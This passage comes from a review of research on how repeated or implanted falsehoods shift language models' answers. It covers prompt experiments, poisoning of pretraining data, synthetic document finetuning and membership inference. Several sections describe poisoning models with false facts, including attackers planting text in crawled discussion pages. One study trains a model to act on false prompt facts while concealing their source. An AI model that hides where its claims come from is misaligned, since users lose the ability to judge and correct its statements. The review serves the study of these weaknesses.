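Few tests cover larger models or models that reason before they answer. Bouleimen and colleagues tried a small reasoning model but dropped it because its answers exceeded the length limit, and left larger ones to future work. *CogBias*, a set of tests for cognitive biases, included two models with at least 70 billion parameters, but it measured biases such as anchoring and stereotyping.

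The closest test comes from Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, whose four models included Gemini 2.5 Pro, a reasoning model that they limited to a very short stretch of reasoning. They showed the models news reports about invented people and asked whether the claims were true. Because the people don't exist, no model could know the answer, and none accepted more than 1% of the claims without a report. The models called these shares of 80 false claims true:

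| Model | One report | Three copies, three outlets | Three copies, one outlet | Three wordings, three outlets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 6% | 71% | 0% | 34% |
| phi4 (14B) | 21% | 90% | 62% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 61% | 100% |

The single-outlet column is the most useful because it shows the effect of repetition without the appearance of several sources. Repetition alone had no effect on Llama. It accepted the claims only when the copies seemed to come from different outlets, so its jump from 6% to 71% looks like an error in judging corroboration rather than an illusory truth effect. Phi4 responded both to repetition alone and to the appearance of different outlets. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted almost any claim after one report, so repetition could make little difference.

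Forcing Gemini 2.5 Pro to choose between true and false hid much of the effect of copies. With only those two options, the share of claims it called true rose from 64% to 76% in this table, which could be chance. When the researchers also allowed the answer "unsure", the share rose from 11% after one report to 59% after three copies from different outlets. After three differently worded reports, the model called every claim true, with or without the "unsure" option. This is reasonable if the reports are independent, but rewrites of a single press release would look the same. *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (2026) describes GroupQA experiments in which paraphrases of one claim could change a model's answer more readily than the same number of diverse documents.

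More copies did not always increase acceptance. With ten copies from different outlets, Llama accepted 44% of the claims and phi4 accepted 50%, both well below their rates with three copies. The longer prompt may explain Llama's drop, because its acceptance also fell, to 40%, when three copies were mixed with seven unrelated reports. Phi4 accepted 93% in that condition, so length does not explain its drop.

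The models' existing knowledge had more influence on their answers about the best-known facts in the experiment. After three copies of a false report, Gemini 2.5 Pro called 16% of falsehoods about these facts true, up from 6%, and phi4 called 24% true, up from 7%. These figures compare three copies with none, so a single copy might have had the same effect.

### Debate, reading and how firmly a model holds an answer

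Conversations and long documents can shift a model's answers far more than a repeated sentence does, but they also supply arguments. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025), pairs of models debated moral dilemmas and safety questions for ten rounds. GPT-5 changed its stated position in 54.7% of cases and Claude 4 Sonnet in 24.9%. In a separate experiment, Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its answers to political survey questions after reading long political texts, and GPT-5 changed 13.5%.

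The debate result is consistent with GPT-5-nano being unaffected by repeated posts. GPT-5 is a larger model, and its opponent was giving it reasons to change its answer. Revising a moral view in response to a good argument is different from mistaking fluency for truth.

The results of the reading experiment are harder to explain by argument alone. Geng and colleagues blanked out between 10 and 200 of the sentences most closely related to each survey topic. After reading the remaining text of conservative documents, Grok 4 still changed 83 to 90% of its answers, compared with 90% when it read the full texts. These percentages are much higher than Grok's overall figure because they cover a small selection of texts and topics. The result suggests that Grok was responding to the general outlook of a text, perhaps by continuing in the voice of the document it had just read. That would be a form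 of imitation that doesn't depend on repeating a claim.

All these studies ask for an answer soon after the exposure, which doesn't show how firmly the model holds it. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, illustrate the problem with a coin whose bias nobody knows. An ideal observer who has seen *k* heads in *n* tosses gives the next toss a probability of heads of:

$$\frac{k+1}{n+2}$$

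One head in two tosses and 20 heads in 40 both give an estimated probability of heads of 0.5. After one more head, the first estimate rises to 0.6 and the second only to about 0.51.

Li and colleagues gave nine models evidence about a coin, then more tosses, and calculated how many new tosses the earlier evidence was worth. It should have been worth the number of tosses it described, but 64 tosses were worth between 20 and 53 new ones when the prompt showed the sequence of results, and between 9 and 151 when it showed only the totals. The largest model, with 397 billion parameters, was no closer to 64 than the smallest, with 8 billion. When models first wrote out the counts in their reasoning, the range narrowed to between 58 and 67.

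A repeated claim and a new claim could receive the same truth rating but respond differently to a correction. Neither Griffin's experiment nor the news-feed study presented contrary evidence after collecting the ratings. If one plain correction removed the credibility a falsehood had gained from repetition, and lowered the rating of an equally rated new falsehood by the same amount, then repetition would have changed the model's answer without making it harder to correct.

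## Experiments on language models: repeating a falsehood in training

Someone judging whether vitamin C prevents colds can't reread most of the advertisements and articles they have seen on the subject, or check who wrote them. They have only what those left in memory. A language model is in much the same position with its training data. Bouleimen and colleagues instead put news feeds in their prompts, so the models still had access to the text while giving their ratings.

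Outsiders may be able to influence what gets repeated in training. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* that attackers could feasibly get text into pretraining data by posting it on public discussion pages. They also devised a way to estimate how much of that text would survive the crawling and filtering before training.

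Training experiments use the number or share of false texts as a proxy for familiarity, and the probability the model assigns to an answer as a proxy for fluency. Some also use that probability to measure belief, which makes it impossible to separate belief from fluency in their results.

### Graded shares of false text

Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026), in *Layer of Truth*, continued the pretraining of four Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on text about 52 well-established facts. Like Fazio and colleagues, they drew on published norms of general knowledge. They paired each fact with a plausible false answer, such as the tiger instead of the cheetah as the fastest animal. The training texts were written as encyclopedia entries, news reports, forum posts, social media captions and academic prose, and the researchers varied the share that gave the false answer rather than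 the true one. The batch size and number of steps suggest that each model saw roughly 900 texts per fact.

They define a model's belief as its preference between the two answers. For a question *x* with a true answer *y*⁺ and a false answer *y*⁻, the measure is:

$$\Delta LL=\log p(y^+\mid x)-\log p(y^-\mid x)$$

Suppose a model gives the true answer, "cheetah", a probability of 0.60 and the false answer, "tiger", 0.03. The difference in log probability is log(0.60/0.03), or about 3.0, so the true answer is more likely. If further training changes these probabilities to 0.05 and 0.50, the difference becomes −2.3 and the false answer is more likely. The difference depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities, so 0.0006 and 0.00003 would also give 3.0, although such a model would almost always answer something else.

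The table below shows the results. The last column is the average difference at the final layer of the 3B model, using only the first token of each answer.

| Share of false training text | False answers, all four models | Average difference, 3B model |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% | about +3 to +4 |
| 50% | 27–33% | −1.5 |
| 90% | over 55% | −4.5 |
| 100% | over 55% | −7.3 |

The percentages appear to describe answers the models wrote out, because another 25–35% of answers were "ambiguous", a category that the log-likelihood measure doesn't have. The paper's abstract overstates the results by reporting that "moderate poisoning (50–100%)" flips over 55% of responses, which is true only at poisoning levels of 90% and 100%. When half the text was false, the models gave false answers at only about half that rate.

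These rates roughly follow the mix of training text. With 10% false text, the 3B model gave 8% false answers and 64% correct ones, so 11% of the answers that matched either candidate were false. With 50% false text, that share was between about a third and a half across the four models. A model that only reproduced the frequencies in the new text would give similar results, which suggests that earlier knowledge offered little protection against the false text.

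However, raising the share of false texts also reduced the number of true ones. At 50%, each fact had about 450 true texts and 450 false ones, while at 100% none of the new training texts contradicted the falsehood. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of repeating the falsehood more often from that of repeating the truth less often.

### Sudden flips and late layers

The share of false preferences often stayed level across several checkpoints (copies of the model saved at different points in training) and then jumped. When all the text was false, a clear shift came after about 1,000 training steps, by which time each fact had appeared roughly 80 times. Churina and colleagues suggest that a false association stays latent until exposure reaches a critical level.

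A gradual change could look the same, because a preference counts as flipped as soon as the difference crosses zero. The 3B model's average final-layer difference was +0.5 at step 100, −4.8 at step 1,161 and −7.3 at step 11,610. It fell by 5.3 over the first thousand or so of these steps, and by only 2.5 over the next ten thousand. This looks more like the diminishing returns that Hassan and Barber found in people than like a sudden change.

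Churina and colleagues looked for where the false answer emerges by converting the hidden state at each layer directly into token probabilities, skipping the later layers. In the 36-layer 3B model, the falsehood took over mainly in layers 25 to 36. On the cheetah question, the poisoned model (the one trained on false text) still favoured "cheetah" at layer 26, switched at around layer 28 and ended up strongly favouring "tiger". Churina and colleagues suggest that such a model retrieves the right answer but fails to carry it through to the output. But the model trained on 10% false text also showed its strongest preference for true answers in the last layers, so the late layers may just be where any answer becomes easiest to read.

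They also tried to reverse the damage by copying a clean model's hidden state at the last token of the prompt into the poisoned model, whose remaining layers then finished the calculation. This restored the preference for the true answer in up to 56.8% of cases. It worked best near the final layers, and less well the more strongly the poisoned model preferred the falsehood. A successful repair doesn't show that the poisoned model still stored the true answer, because the copied state came from a model that did, and near the last layer copying that state is almost the same as copying the answer.

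### Why a shift in log-likelihood is not enough

Log-probability stands in for fluency, so the log-likelihood difference between two answers measures how much more fluent one is than the other. If the same difference is also used to measure belief, an experiment can't show that a model has mistaken fluency for truth, because the two measures are always identical. An experiment on people would have the same flaw if it measured their belief in a statement by how fast they read it.

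*Layer of Truth* contains some evidence that doesn't depend on this measure. When asked to explain a false answer, models at early checkpoints invented reasons, such as that helium has atomic number 4 because its nucleus has four protons. Later in training, they kept the false answers but could no longer explain them, and one just repeated that 5 × 6 = 25. The researchers also asked questions in Russian after training the models on English text. Correct answers became rarer in Russian too, but the models more often gave ambiguous answers there instead of giving the false one.

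The models also did worse on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning, and Churina and colleagues attribute the decline to the false text. The 3B model's score fell from 0.53 to between 0.37 and 0.41. But a 3B model trained in the same way on text without the falsehoods lost about as much, 0.15 to 0.17, by its later checkpoints. Narrow training alone therefore seems enough to explain the first 3B model's drop.

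Comparing the likelihoods of two answers can also make a model seem to prefer the truth when it has no preference. Suppose that half of the texts solve a problem correctly and the other half are split equally among ten wrong answers. A model that copies these frequencies gives the right answer a probability of 50% and each wrong answer 5%. The right answer is then ten times as likely as any one wrong answer, even though the wrong answers together are just as likely as the right one.

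Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models from scratch on mathematical problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with an error. When the errors were random, the largest model, with 86 million parameters, preferred the correct solution to the particular error it had seen in 87% of pairs. But the correct solution had only 59% of the total probability when he counted all the errors that could have occurred. When the errors came from a consistent false rule, the correct solution had no advantage at any size from 3.5 to 86 million parameters. It did have an advantage over another consistent false rule, which corrupted only the first step of a solution.

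This helps explain why repetition is a particular danger in training. Random mistakes split probability among many wrong answers, while a repeated falsehood concentrates all of it on one. But mathematical rules are much more regular than facts about animals or capital cities, so the exact percentages may not apply to such facts.

### From a false answer to a wrong decision

Researchers can avoid the problem with log-likelihood by asking a model to use a claim in a form that did not appear in its training data. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained eight models, with 0.5 to 48 billion parameters, on false statements about capitals, such as the claim that the capital of France is Berlin. The main experiment used 1,000 statements for each altered fact. They trained control models on the same text with the true capitals.

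They then used each model's answers to play a game. A board shows eight cities, and the model answers seven yes-or-no questions, each asking whether a country's capital is one of four named cities. A fixed rule picks the city that best fits the answers and can correct one mistake. The training text contained nothing about the game. Four of the models gave these results:

| Model | Prefers the false capital when compared directly | Game picks the false capital, after true / false training | Game picks the true capital, after true / false training |
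|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100% | 7% / 21% | 57% / 34% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 99% | 3% / 13% | 88% / 62% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99% | 1% / 3% | 96% / 88% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 100% | 0.3% / 3% | 99% / 96% |

False training raised the rate of false picks by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points across all eight models, although the models assigned a higher probability to the false capital in at least 95.8% of direct comparisons. A model can assign "Berlin" a higher probability than "Paris" at the end of a sentence about France's capital and still answer most of the game's questions as if the capital were Paris. Allen-Zhu and Li's models also learned to recite biographies without being able to use the facts in them. A large shift in log-likelihood is therefore a poor indicator of what else training has changed.

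A direct comparison can also miss real changes in a model's preferences. In an experiment with 500 statements per fact, the smallest model still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases, but its average margin in those cases had shrunk from 18.4 to 0.15 natural-log units per token. In the cases that had flipped, the false capital was ahead by only 0.30. The preferences had moved by similar amounts in both groups, which is another reason not to read much into abrupt flips. Of the 63 boards on which the game's pick changed from the true capital to the false one, 26 involved facts that still passed the comparison.

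Training on the correct facts doesn't always undo the damage. In one version of the experiment, poisoned models given further training on the truth preferred the right capital in at least 96.4% of comparisons, but the game then picked the right city only 10.8% of the time, slightly worse than chance. Clean models given the same correction reached 88.4%. The game picked the false capital on only 25 of 825 boards, so the poisoned models were not still favoring the falsehood. Their yes-or-no answers had become almost random. When the original training had mixed the false statements with true ones instead of replacing them, the game still picked the right city 82.7% of the time after correction.

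Tian and Rizoiu also tested a claim that had spread in real life. Facebook posts about Australia's 2019–20 bushfires said that more than 180 people had been arrested for arson in New South Wales. Police had taken legal action against 183 people, but had charged only 24 with deliberately lighting fires. After models were trained on the posts, 15 of 36 answers to open-ended prompts stated that people had been arrested for arson, compared with 3 of 36 after training on corrected versions and 1 of 36 after training on neutral text. Only seven of the 15 answers gave the number as 183, and others gave 13, 18 or 133.

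A follow-up experiment varied the number and the wording separately. Models trained on passages that mentioned arrests for arson learned the false claim even when the passages gave the correct figure of 24. Models trained on passages with the correct legal wording never learned it, even when the figure given was 183. The models had learned a claim they could express in new ways, and had not just memorised a string of words. But they may have had little other information about the arrests, in which case they were learning from a bad source rather than overriding something they knew.

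### Implanting facts with synthetic documents

A model that has accepted a false claim should draw conclusions from it and defend it when challenged. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested whether models do this after synthetic document finetuning. The researchers first wrote a detailed description of a world in which a falsehood was true. A language model then generated 40,000 documents set in that world, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers. The researchers trained a second model on these documents and an equal number of ordinary web pages. Most of the experiments implanted one falsehood at a time in Llama 3.3 70B.

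The 24 falsehoods ranged from believable recent events to the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. One was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. To test whether the model would use the cake claim, the researchers asked it to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial kitchen and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. They also told it that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense, and had another model argue against the falsehood for four turns.

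Models trained on the documents usually applied the falsehood and stood by it, except when it contradicted basic knowledge. Models given the falsehood only in a prompt also applied it, but often gave it up when challenged. Letting Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before answering, reason for up to 1,200 tokens made almost no difference. Larger models accepted the falsehoods at least as readily as smaller ones.

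In the gravity example, the model used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems, but correctly identified the law as false when asked to find the errors in a text that stated it. This example is the closest to the person who can say that the skirt is a kilt, because the model still had the knowledge needed to reject the claim but didn't always use it.

Slocum and colleagues also trained probes on the models' hidden states. Probes trained on ordinary true and false statements classified most implanted falsehoods as true, except the most blatant ones. In a harder test, probes trained specifically to tell implanted falsehoods from true statements caught most of the falsehoods but missed the most plausible. The model may still believe a falsehood that a probe can detect, because the synthetic documents used words expressing surprise more often than ordinary web text, and the probes may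 have detected traces of that style.

Some of their side experiments tested repetition more directly. In one, they kept the amount of training fixed but replaced many of the 40,000 documents with repeats of a smaller set. This did not weaken the models' belief in the more plausible falsehoods, but it did weaken belief in blatant ones, in one case from 80% to 50%. In another experiment, they kept 40,000 documents but made them less varied, which hardly affected answers to direct questions but led the models to draw fewer conclusions from the falsehood. Repetition with little variety may therefore be enough to change a model's answer, while a change in its wider reasoning depends more on variety.

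The apparent standing of the people and institutions in the documents did not affect how well training instilled the falsehoods. However, the probability the model gave the false option in a multiple-choice test before training explained about 60% of the variation in success on most measures. The experiment doesn't show whether this is an effect of fluency, since a false claim can have a high probability because its wording is familiar or because it is plausible.

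Besides repeating the claim, the documents give reasons for it, corroborate each other and spell out its consequences. A person who read thousands of them and saw no sign that they were fake would have fair grounds for believing the claim. Synthetic documents can produce something close to a settled false belief, but they don't isolate the effect of familiarity because they also supply apparent evidence.

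### False facts in a marked part of the prompt

Training can also make a model accept false claims that never appeared in its training data. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) set out to make a single model that would believe any statement placed in a marked section of its prompt. They trained Qwen3-8B on synthetic documents about many false facts and some true ones, with the relevant fact in the marked section before each document. They then put new false facts in that section and asked the model questions about them.

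The main measure, the belief rate, is the share of responses that act on the false fact without mentioning the prompt as its source. On simple questions about new facts, the belief rate was 0.09 for the original model, 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after training on 10,000. When the original model's responses acted on a false fact, they almost always named the prompt as the source. After training, responses often presented the fact as the model's own knowledge and included made-up supporting details.

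The new facts came from the same generator as the training facts, which probably made the test easier. The trained model did nearly as well as models trained separately on each falsehood at working out consequences and making estimates, but it abandoned its answers more often when challenged. In one test, the user challenged it by asking whether it was sure and then saying that authoritative sources disagreed.

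To look for hidden disbelief, Sutradhar and Roger used a "Jacobian lens", which translates hidden states in the middle layers into the words they make more likely. They measured how strongly words such as "false" and "wrong" came up. When the marked section contained a false fact, these words were prominent in the original model. In the trained model, they were no more prominent than for a true statement. This suggests that the trained model wasn't internally representing the claim as false, although the absence of such words is weaker evidence than a direct sign of belief.

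A second stage of training rewarded the model for acting on the fact without mentioning the prompt. This raised the belief rate on several tests, but it trained the model on the same behaviour that the belief rate measures. Sutradhar and Roger point out that the model could have learned to hide where a claim came from without believing it any more firmly.

Even the first stage shows that belief-like behaviour can arise without repetition of the claim. The model had never trained on the new falsehoods, and each appeared in a short statement in the prompt. Its training documents had repeatedly treated whatever was in the marked section as true. When the researchers trained on 40 facts, increasing the number of documents per fact from one to 500 raised the belief rate on new facts only from 0.21 to 0.32. A model that repeats a falsehood, reasons from it and doesn't flag it as false may therefore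 have learned to treat a certain kind of text as true, without any familiarity with the falsehood.

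## Tests of whether language models remember where information came from

Someone who remembers hearing a claim from a liar can discount it, even if it sounds familiar. A language model could do the same with information in its weights only if training left some record of its source.

Researchers have tested three separate abilities: recognising text from training, distinguishing words the model wrote from words a user supplied, and distinguishing what the model read in the prompt from what it recalled from its weights. These tests use a text's log-probability, a pattern in the hidden states, or how often the model calls an item "old" as a proxy for familiarity. They treat a correct answer about a source, from either the model or a classifier that reads its hidden states, as evidence that the model remembers that source.

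### Recognising and recalling a sentence from training

In *Recognition, recall, and retention of few-shot memories in large language models*, Orhan (2023) gave 19 models, with between 125 million and 13 billion parameters, a little extra training on 600 sentences from blog posts too recent to be in their original training data. To test recognition, Orhan compared a model's loss (its negative log-probability) on a studied sentence with its loss on a new one, and counted the answer as correct if the studied sentence had the lower loss. To test recall, Orhan gave the model the first half of a studied sentence to complete.

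After a single exposure, almost all the models distinguished the sentences they had seen from new ones nearly perfectly, even when the new sentence was a paraphrase or differed by one synonym. Most needed three exposures to recall the sentences. After one exposure to strings of random words, the models also gave those strings a higher probability than new, ordinary sentences, so a low loss can reflect recent exposure to nonsense. When Orhan continued training one model on news articles, its recall dropped sharply within about ten updates, while its recognition declined much less.

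This resembles how a person can find a sentence familiar but be unable to reproduce it. However, a single signal could explain both results. Suppose that training raises the probability of each of a sentence's 20 tokens from 0.2 to 0.4. These gains add up to a rise of about 14 in the log-probability of the whole sentence, which is easy to detect in a recognition test. But if some other token has a probability of 0.5 at any step, the model writes that token instead and fails the recall test, which requires every token to be right.

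The test also didn't require the models to report whether they had seen a sentence, because Orhan made the comparison for them. The conditions were favourable because Orhan searched for the training settings that gave the best memory and tested recognition right after training.

### Detecting exposure after ordinary pretraining

People who want to know whether a developer trained a model on a particular book use a similar test, called membership inference. They compute a score for each passage, such as the model's loss with its sign reversed, and check whether passages from the training data score higher than others. The usual summary is the AUC, short for "area under the curve". It is the probability that a randomly chosen training passage scores higher than a randomly chosen unseen one, with ties counting as half:

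$$\text{AUC}=P(s_{\text{seen}}>s_{\text{unseen}})+\tfrac12P(s_{\text{seen}}=s_{\text{unseen}})$$

If three training passages score 3, 5 and 8 and three unseen ones score 2, 4 and 6, the training passage scores higher in six of the nine possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.67. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Orhan's recognition accuracy is almost the same measure, and it was close to 1.

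The AUC is much lower for text from ordinary pretraining. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) compared passages from the training and test portions of the Pile, a large public collection of text, in models trained on it. Loss alone gave an AUC of 0.513 for the largest model, which had 12 billion parameters. Duan and colleagues attribute such results partly to the amount of training data, most of which is used about once, and partly to overlap between the training and test passages. On average, about a third of the seven-word sequences in the Wikipedia test passages also occurred in the training data.

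A passage can also have a low loss just because it is simple. One remedy is to subtract a second model's loss on the same passage, to account for how predictable the passage would be anyway. This raised the largest model's AUC to 0.558.

In *OLMo-Detect*, published in October 2026, Shi, Xiang and colleagues ran a stricter test on OLMo 2, a family of models with fully public training data. They matched training passages and unseen passages on wording and, where they could, on quality and date, and discarded unseen passages that overlapped heavily with the training data. A classifier that used only the words of a passage, without access to the model, had an AUC of 0.50, no better than chance. The best methods that used the model averaged 0.68. One of them, which adjusts the loss for how far a standard compression program can shrink the passage, reached 0.78 on text from the middle stage of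 training but only 0.59 on text from pretraining. Shi and colleagues attribute the difference to the curated maths problems in the middle stage.

More powerful methods train many extra models for comparison. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes and Shumailov, 2025) reports that these methods can succeed on pretrained models, but their AUCs remain below 0.7 in practical settings.

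Most single passages therefore leave only a faint trace, but Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Up Membership Inference* that detection works when a test combines evidence from many documents. If the scores are normally distributed and the passages are independent, averaging over 100 passages raises an AUC of 0.55 to about 0.90. Repetition should also help, since Duan and colleagues found that detection improved when a model had trained on the same text several times.

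The tests seem to detect traces of a passage's exact wording. When Duan and colleagues changed a small fraction of the tokens in training passages, the tests classified the passages as unseen, often more strongly than passages that really were unseen. Tests that fail after such light edits can't show whether a claim appeared in the training data in other words.

Some evidence suggests that models also retain a trace of when they learned something. In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) trained a model with about a billion parameters in six successive stages on facts about 16,000 people, replacing their names with made-up ones. Probes could then distinguish names in the first stage from names in the last with over 90% accuracy, including names the probes had not trained on. After further training, the model itself could correctly report a name's stage about 80% of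 the time.

This signal is closer to a record of an event than a low loss is, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues showed that loss and confidence don't fully explain it. But it may not be a date. Retraining on an early stage moved its names to the "most recent" position, and training longer on one stage pushed its names in the same direction. The line from "never seen" to "seen" also put the six stages in the right order. These results would fit a graded strength that fades as training continues. But simple fading doesn't explain why the signal outlasted 30 further passes through all the data in mixed order, with accuracy still at about 63%. Even a record of when a model learned a claim would not identify who made the claim.

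### Familiar parts in new combinations

When the studied material is in the prompt, experimenters can ask the model itself recognition questions. Cao, Schooler and Zafarani (2025) did this in *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models*, testing for seven effects from research on human memory, mainly in GPT-4.1. In the most informative experiment, they showed the model 980 pairings of invented objects with invented locations, then asked whether each of 1,960 pairs was old or new. The new pairs recombined objects and locations from the list, so every part was familiar and the model could recognize a pair as new only by remembering the original pairings.

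Some objects and locations had one partner on the list and others had up to 20. As the number of partners rose from one to 20, the model's acceptance of new pairs rose from 17% to 53%, while its acceptance of old pairs stayed nearly constant (97% to 99%). Cao and colleagues interpret this as evidence resembling familiarity. The result fits single-signal theories of recognition, which predict that a new pair will seem older the more often its parts have appeared. People also make more of these errors when items have more partners. In one earlier study, their error rate rose from 9% to 22% as the number of partners went from one to four.

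The figure for 20 partners needs some caution because the study list at that level already included all 400 possible pairings of the 20 objects and 20 locations, leaving no unused pairing for the test. But errors had begun to rise at three partners. They also rose during the test, from 13% among the earliest questions to 65% among the latest. Repeating the objects and locations in each question would have made them more familiar, but the prompt was also getting longer and harder to search.

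How well a model recognizes words from a list can depend on where the list appears in the prompt. Chauvet (2024), in *Memory GAPS*, gave Mistral-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, a list of 48 words. When the list and the question were in one message, the model accepted every studied word and no others. When the list was at the start of a conversation and the questions came in later messages, it accepted 46% of the studied words and between 41% and 50% of the new ones. It appears not to have been using the list at all in the second setup. When asked in one such session for the first word, the second word and so on, it named fruits that were not on the list.

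### A model's own words and a user's

In psychology, reality monitoring is the ability to tell what you perceived from what you imagined. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard, 2026) adapts a human test of this ability for six open models from the Gemma 3 and Llama families. On some trials, the model received a pair of words and had to repeat the second. On others, it received only the first word and had to generate the second. It then had to classify the second word as one it was given or one it generated.

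When the question came straight after each pair, all six models identified their own words every time. They did less well on supplied words, mainly because they sometimes failed to copy the word correctly in the first place. In a second experiment, the models worked through a block of 10 or 20 pairs before any questions about sources. In half of the runs, they also received feedback on whether each answer was right. Average accuracy fell a long way:

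| Delayed test | Words the user supplied | Words the model produced |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 76.3% | 38.5% |
| Feedback | 56.5% | 56.7% |
| Overall | 66.4% | 47.6% |

Ranjan and colleagues interpret the models' higher accuracy on supplied words as matching human source monitoring, in which perceived items leave more detailed memories. A bias towards one answer is a simpler explanation. Without feedback, the models labelled 76% of the supplied words and 62% of their own as "from outside". A model that applied that label to 70% of words, regardless of their source, would score 70% on supplied words and 30% on its own without remembering anything.

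The standard way to separate memory from bias is a measure called *d′*. If *H* is the rate of saying "mine" to the model's own words, *F* is the rate of saying "mine" to supplied words, and *z* converts a proportion into standard deviations on a bell curve, then:

$$d'=z(H)-z(F)$$

A *d′* of zero means that the answers carry no information about the source. Without feedback, most of the models were close to zero. The exception was Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, which scored about 2.0 after the shorter lists, equivalent to about 84% correct for someone with no bias. With feedback, the smallest model, Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters, had a *d′* of −0.95 after the shorter lists, which is hidden in the averages. It tended to swap the sources, attributing its own words to the user and vice versa, which it could not have done consistently without some information about the source.

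Ranjan and colleagues left the software's default length limit unchanged. If the earlier conversation fitted within that limit, it remained in the prompt, and the models could have looked up the answer. They would have had to check the user's messages specifically, because the model's replies contained the second word on both kinds of trial, whether or not the user had supplied it. The result is therefore better described as a failure to search a transcript than as a loss of memory. The test involved only single words and did not include the most capable current models.

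The failure could still matter for judgements of truth. If a model guesses at a fact early in a conversation and later mistakes the guess for something the user said, it has in effect counted one report twice. Its confidence would not help catch the error, because in the delayed test the models were about as confident in wrong answers about the source as in right ones.

### The prompt or the weights

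Developers often give a model relevant documents along with a question so that it will base its answer on them. If the model already learned the same information in training, its answer may agree with the documents without depending on them. In *The Attribution Blind Spot*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) looked for a sign of this inside nine models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families.

They ran each model twice on the same request, once with a passage from Wikipedia in the prompt and once without it. At each layer *ℓ*, they subtracted the hidden state without the passage, *h⁰*, from the hidden state with it, *hᶜ*. They then measured how far the difference lay along a fixed direction *v*, the one along which such differences varied most:

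$$\text{shift}_\ell=\langle h^c_\ell-h^0_\ell,\;v_\ell\rangle$$

This gives one number per layer, or 10 to 23 numbers per passage. A simple classifier then learned to use these numbers to distinguish passages that were supposedly in the training data from passages that supposedly were not. Its AUC ranged from 0.71 to 0.95 across the nine models, compared with 0.55 to 0.60 for the best score based on the passage's likelihood.

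Even if these figures are accurate, they measure exposure, not the source of an answer. A model may have memorised a passage and still read it from the prompt, and Yu and colleagues say their method can't certify which source the model used for any one answer.

It is also doubtful whether the method detects exposure. The passages came from WikiMIA, a collection that sorts Wikipedia pages by date, with old pages counted as training data and recent ones as unseen. The two groups therefore describe different events and mention different years, and these differences can reveal which group a passage belongs to. In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) trained a classifier on the words of the passages alone, without using a language model. It identified 94.7% of the "training" passages while wrongly accepting 5% of the others. The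 best published method that did use a model identified 43.2%.

Hidden states contain a lot of information about a text's topic and period, so a classifier trained on them could learn the same shortcut. A likelihood score can't learn from labelled examples, so the gap between 0.55–0.60 and 0.71–0.95 is less impressive than it looks. A classifier that used only the hidden state for the passage, with no comparison between two runs, already averaged 0.76, against 0.84 for the full method.

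Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 may also have trained on pages from both groups, since they came out in 2024. Das and colleagues give the cut-offs as before 2017 and after the start of 2023, and note that the collection suits only models trained between those dates. Yu and colleagues date the start of the "unseen" group even earlier, to February 2018. If the models did train on both groups, the high AUCs more plausibly reflect differences between the two periods than whether the models had seen the pages.

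Yu and colleagues tested whether topic could explain their result. They paired each "training" passage with the most similar "unseen" one, and in three models the AUC changed by no more than 0.06. But the matched passages still came from different periods, so this test controls for topic but not date. They also found AUCs from 0.84 to 0.97 on a collection of book excerpts. Date is a problem there too, since the unseen books all came out in 2023 or later, and the word-only classifier of Das and colleagues reached 0.91 on the same excerpts.

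On MIMIR, the benchmark that Duan and colleagues built from the Pile, the method's score fell to between 0.48 and 0.55, which is no better than guessing. We would expect this drop if the method had been relying on dates, because MIMIR removes that clue. Yu and colleagues instead blame the benchmark, saying that its two groups come from different collections of text. Their explanation is hard to accept because Duan and colleagues describe drawing both groups from the same sources, and using different collections should make the groups easier for a classifier to separate.

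This isn't proof, however, because the benchmark's labels describe what was in the Pile, and the newer models that Yu and colleagues tested had other training data, which may include the "unseen" Wikipedia passages. If it does, even a perfect detector of exposure would fail. The OLMo 2 passages would make a much better test, because the training data is public and the words alone don't reveal which passages are in it.

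Experimenters can also find out which source an answer came from by making the information in the prompt and the weights conflict, as Sutradhar and Roger did with false facts. Their results show that at least one small model can attribute a claim to its prompt when the claim conflicts with what it has learned, and that training can stop it from doing so.

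## Evidence from inside the model: signals that a name or topic is familiar

A language model that invents a birthplace for a well-known person may have recognised the name and guessed the rest. Its answer can't confirm this, but its hidden states might, because they can show whether the model recognised the name before it wrote anything. To look for this signal, some researchers estimate familiarity from how accurately the model answers questions about a name, and others from how many views its Wikipedia page gets. Neither method counts how often the name appeared in the training data.

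### Sparse autoencoders

The hidden states of Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, are lists of 3,584 numbers, and a single number usually plays a part in many unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites such a list as a much longer one made up mostly of zeros. In the version that Chen, Fan and colleagues used in *HalluSAE* (2026), the longer list has 131,072 entries, of which only about 30 are active at a time. Each entry, called a latent or a feature, has its own fixed direction, and the autoencoder rebuilds the hidden state by adding up the directions of the active features:

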